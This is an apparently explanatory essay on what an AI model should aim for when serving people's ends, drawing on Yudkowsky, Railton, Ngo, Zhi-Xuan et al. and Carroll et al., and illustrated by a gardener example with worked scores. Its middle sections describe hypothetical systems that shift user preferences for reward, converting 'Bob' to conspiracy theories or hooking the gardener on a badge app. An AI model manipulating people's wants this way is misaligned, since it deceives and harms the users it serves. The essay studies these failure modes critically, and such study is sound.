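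Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were and had grown up further together. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. The third condition matters when someone's desires conflict with their ideals. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely says that he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred wants in the sense that the AI should act on.

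The American philosopher Peter Railton made a similar proposal about a single person's good in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If he fully understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids instead. Railton judges Lonnie's good by what the informed Lonnie would want for the real Lonnie, who still has his limitations. The informed Lonnie would not need a medical guidebook, but he might well want the real Lonnie to carry one.

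For the gardener, the assistant's choice depends on how reflection changes the 4. She might think about the holidays she has missed and realise that much of her pleasure was pride in saving money, which she no longer needs to do. If the 4 falls to 1, growing is worth 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and buying is worth 1, so the assistant should buy. If it stays above 2, the assistant should leave the garden alone.

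People who reflect equally carefully could end up with different values. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity (replacing many values with a few broader ones) and conservatism (keeping the values one already has). Utilitarians give simplicity a lot of weight and come to care about most things mainly for their effect on welfare. A gardener who reflected in this way might decide that gardening matters only because it makes her happy, and so turn her acquired end back into a means. A more conservative gardener with the same information would keep it as an end.

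Ngo adds that people feel a strong urge to systematise their moral views but rarely their tastes in food. A love of gardening is probably more like a taste in food, so a system that simplified people's hobbies as much as some philosophers simplify morality would likely remove ends that those people would have kept.

Too much reflection could also turn someone into a different person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that switch on and off, would end up empty. The education needed to turn the hunter into the scientist would give him new goals, not just better ways to hunt. An assistant that served those new goals would be of no use to the hunter.

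Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. He used "spread" for uncertainty about what the person would want, and "muddle" for contradictions, such as not wanting a banana if you get one but complaining if you don't. The greater any of these is, the less the system should act on the extrapolation. He also thought that in everyday life people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because they do it badly and are too inclined to interfere.

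An assistant that kept to this everyday limit could show the gardener how many hours her vegetables take and what she might do instead, and then respect her decision. That would correct mistaken beliefs without changing her ends. It would do little for the walker if she has already heard about her knees and still disagrees. That is a drawback, but an assistant that could overrule her for her own good would probably do more harm, given how uncertain any extrapolation is.

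### Bargaining instead of sorting

Ngo has also argued that sorting goals into means and ends is a mistake, using a comparison with genes. Plants hardly ever lose the genes for chlorophyll, because those genes came early and so many later ones depend on them that replacing them would break too much. We could call these genes "terminal" and call other genes "instrumental", because they help plants with chlorophyll to survive. These labels would make some correct predictions, but they would wrongly suggest that preserving chlorophyll is a goal of evolution.

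Ngo thinks human goals develop in a similar way. We start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies "become crystallized" as goals, and we then find strategies for achieving those. The resulting goals can be richer than the ones we started with. We can describe which goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without assuming that some are terminal by nature.

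On this view, we don't need to ask whether gardening is really an end. Ngo tentatively advises helping a person's goals cooperate, especially by finding compromises that keep the most important parts of each. For example, the gardener could grow half her vegetables and buy the rest. She would get 2 for the food, −1.5 for the labour and −0.5 for the expense. If a smaller plot gave her three quarters of the pleasure of gardening, that would add 3, for a total of 3. This is the same total as for the full garden, and she would have more free time.

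Critics replied that the theory does not explain why people do many jobs for years without growing to love them, or why they love other things for their own sake the first time they try them. They also objected that only instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what they lead to. An assistant that bargained on behalf of "wanting spinach" would still need to know whether the person liked spinach or ate it for their health to predict what would satisfy them.

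Another critic accepted much of Ngo's description but doubted that the process was a good one. The critic compared a mind to an organisation whose founders hire staff, who then hire more staff. A mind drops most subgoals once they stop being useful, but some persist, like employees who are hard to dismiss, and the founders may end up pushed around by the people they hired. A small research charity that grew into a giant corporation would also acquire new goals, such as making a profit and beating its rivals. The critic suggested that the founders should press a button to keep the charity to its original purpose if doing so had no downside.

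Ngo used the same comparison to answer another objection, arguing that new employees are not simply a loss to the existing ones. Ngo also argued that a mind cannot create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. This may be true of a long project such as learning a craft. But people can often work out what to do directly from a goal they already have. For example, someone can drive to the shop for chocolate without becoming fond of driving.

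Bargaining also tends to favour the stronger goals. The hand-washer's strongest goal may be his urge to wash, and if that urge prevailed, he would spend even longer washing. To make the bargain fair, someone would have to limit each goal's influence, which still requires judging the goals. Looking for compromises is a good way to find options such as the half-size garden, but a system needs another standard to choose between them.

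### The norms of an assistant's role

All the answers so far place the target among a person's wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume it knows exactly what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind a request and lets those values change, without manipulating the person. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

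One argument for this view is that an assistant cannot always use information to decide which preferences to serve. If someone changes their mind because they have learned something, the assistant can usually serve the better-informed preference. But people's preferences also drift, or change when they deliberately take up a new way of life, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones need be better informed. Many acquired ends are like this; the Saturday baker, for example, did not have to learn any new fact to come to love baking.

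Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that developers already do something similar. When people compare a language model's answers during training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. These judgments are evidence about a standard, though developers often call them preferences.

One objection is that this only postpones the problem. An assistant told to respect her values still has to work out whether gardening is one of them. To allow acceptable changes in her values without manipulating her, it also has to know which changes are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that they have no definitive list of norms, and that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences.

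Human assistants often do their jobs well without a theory of ends. A housekeeper who was unsure whether her employer loved the garden would ask before digging it up. The norms of a role like hers cannot replace the other targets, but a system can use them to decide how to behave before anyone has settled which target is right.

How much this matters depends on what the system can affect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an ordinary reward function can be adequate for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. The gardener's case shows that a task can be less narrow than it looks, because an order for carrots could end her gardening. Dale and Saad similarly suggest that an assistant that can affect only its owner may be fine following the owner's preferences, but that a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend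 on any one person's whims.

### Serving an end can create one

An assistant that spends years with someone will also change what they want. Carroll and colleagues model this as a person who can be in different states of mind, each with its own reward function, where the system's actions affect which state comes next. These reward functions can score the same event differently, so the designers must decide which score to use.

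In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob does not want this, so he scores the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he scores each exposure at +100. If the system scores each exposure by the reward function Bob has at the time, three exposures give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. It will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

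A system could create an acquired end in the same way. Suppose the gardener's hobby scores 3 a week and her assistant could steer her towards an app that awards badges for watering. For four weeks she finds the app dull and scores it at 1 a week. Then she starts to want the badges for themselves, a case of value capture, and scores it at 5. After four weeks the app's total is 4 points, against 12 for ordinary gardening. It overtakes gardening after eight weeks, and after a year its total is 244 against 156. The assistant would have served her present ends every week, including one it had created because badges are easy to supply.

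One remedy is to keep the reward function fixed from the start, so that the system gains nothing by changing what the person wants. But if Bob already believed the conspiracy theories when the system learned his reward function, it would keep showing them to him, and would try to convert him back if he lost interest. Retraining the system later might not help, because by then he might ask for more conspiracy theories.

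Holding a person's original ends fixed can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. A system that served this ambition would encourage him to become one. He would then hate the life, scoring it at −10 at every step, but the system would keep encouraging him because his original reward function favoured poetry.

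The main danger for acquired ends is that new ones would never form. An assistant that had supplied the Saturday baker with free loaves from her first year would have served her well at the time, but she might never have come to love baking. Most chores never become ends, so we can't conclude that assistants should leave people to do them. But an assistant could offer help that the person is free to refuse, and keep checking whether they still want it.

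Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment counts, and find a flaw in each:

| What the system aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person at each moment | It may make them easier to please |
| Satisfy the person as they are at the end | It has even more reason to change them, because their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Satisfy the person as they were at the start | It may hold them to old ends, or make their later selves miserable |
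| Satisfy the person as they would have become without the system | It does not aim for any improvement beyond that, and may still influence them badly |
| Satisfy the person at each moment, without changing how their wants would have developed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Look only one step ahead | It becomes less capable, and may still offer clickbait |
| Satisfy one privileged set of preferences, such as idealised ones | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may push the person away from it |
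| Act only if every possible self would find this at least as good as inaction, and choose the best such option | Inaction may be the only option left |

Better mathematics would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the story. Bob's scores could equally belong to someone who hates opera until a friend takes him to a few performances. The reward functions do not include how the change came about or whether it was good for him, which we need to know to tell the cases apart.

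### Acting while unsure

An assistant will usually have to act before anyone has settled these questions. In the gardener's case, either possible mistake leaves her 2 worse off each season. If gardening is an end and the assistant buys the vegetables, she gets 1 instead of 3. If gardening is only a means and the assistant keeps her growing them, she gets −1 instead of 1. So if nothing else differed, the assistant should act on whichever possibility was more likely.

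But some mistakes are harder to undo. Suppose the assistant lets her plot to a neighbour for ten years. If she loved gardening, she loses 2 × 10 = 20. If the assistant wrongly leaves her with the garden, she will probably complain within a season, having lost 2. If p is the probability that gardening is an end for her, the assistant should let the plot only if:

20 × p < 2 × (1 − p)

So p must be below 1/11, or about 9%. The assistant should keep the garden even if it thinks she is fairly unlikely to love gardening.

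The first mistake may also be harder to notice. People who have to do work they dislike usually say so, but someone who loses a garden may adapt and stop missing it, so her later contentment would not show that the assistant was right. Counting a means as an end can be just as dangerous, though, if the system is powerful and nobody can correct it, as with the robot courier on the stairs. Which error deserves more caution depends mostly on whether the person can still object and reverse it.

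Dale and Saad make a related point by comparing our civilisation to a child with a long life ahead. The child must not adopt goals that would destroy their future, but can make smaller mistakes as long as they eventually overcome them.

The half-size garden shows how a system might act without choosing a target. Suppose that reflection would cut the pleasure of gardening to a quarter, so that a full garden gives 1 and a half-size one gives 0.75:

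| Option | Original drives | Present ends | Idealised preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grow everything, as now | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Grow half and buy half | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Buy everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last rule that Carroll and colleagues consider applies to a person's possible selves, but we can also apply it to rival targets. Growing half is at least as good in every column as carrying on as she does now, so the assistant may suggest it. Buying everything fails because it is worse for her present ends. This result is fragile, because if the smaller plot gave her only 2.5 for gardening, growing half would score only 2.5 for her present ends and the rule would leave her growing everything.

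A bolder system could average the columns. If each target were equally likely to be right, growing everything would score about 0.67, growing half 1.25 and buying everything 1. Averaging works here because all three targets measure the same few things. Putting a person's comfort and a moral ideal on one scale is much harder, and the average would depend heavily on how the designers did it.

Yudkowsky suggested treating action and restraint differently. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, if gardening might be an end, that is a reason to protect the garden, but not to make its owner spend more time there. Yudkowsky also thought that when a young system's predictions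 became too uncertain, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

More simply, a household assistant can ask the gardener. It could also offer vegetable deliveries for a month in winter, when the garden needs little work, and then for one bed in summer. She could cancel at any time, and the assistant would learn from her choices without risking the garden.

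Caution can also do harm. Dale and Saad cautiously propose that several AI systems must agree before they act, but they point out that this is much less appealing in situations such as motorway driving, where waiting can be dangerous. Inaction can also prolong a bad situation. When the hand-washer feels his compulsion, he might object to any treatment, so a system that needed the approval of every possible self would leave him untreated. If he has asked for help in a calmer moment, a good assistant should help him find a therapist.
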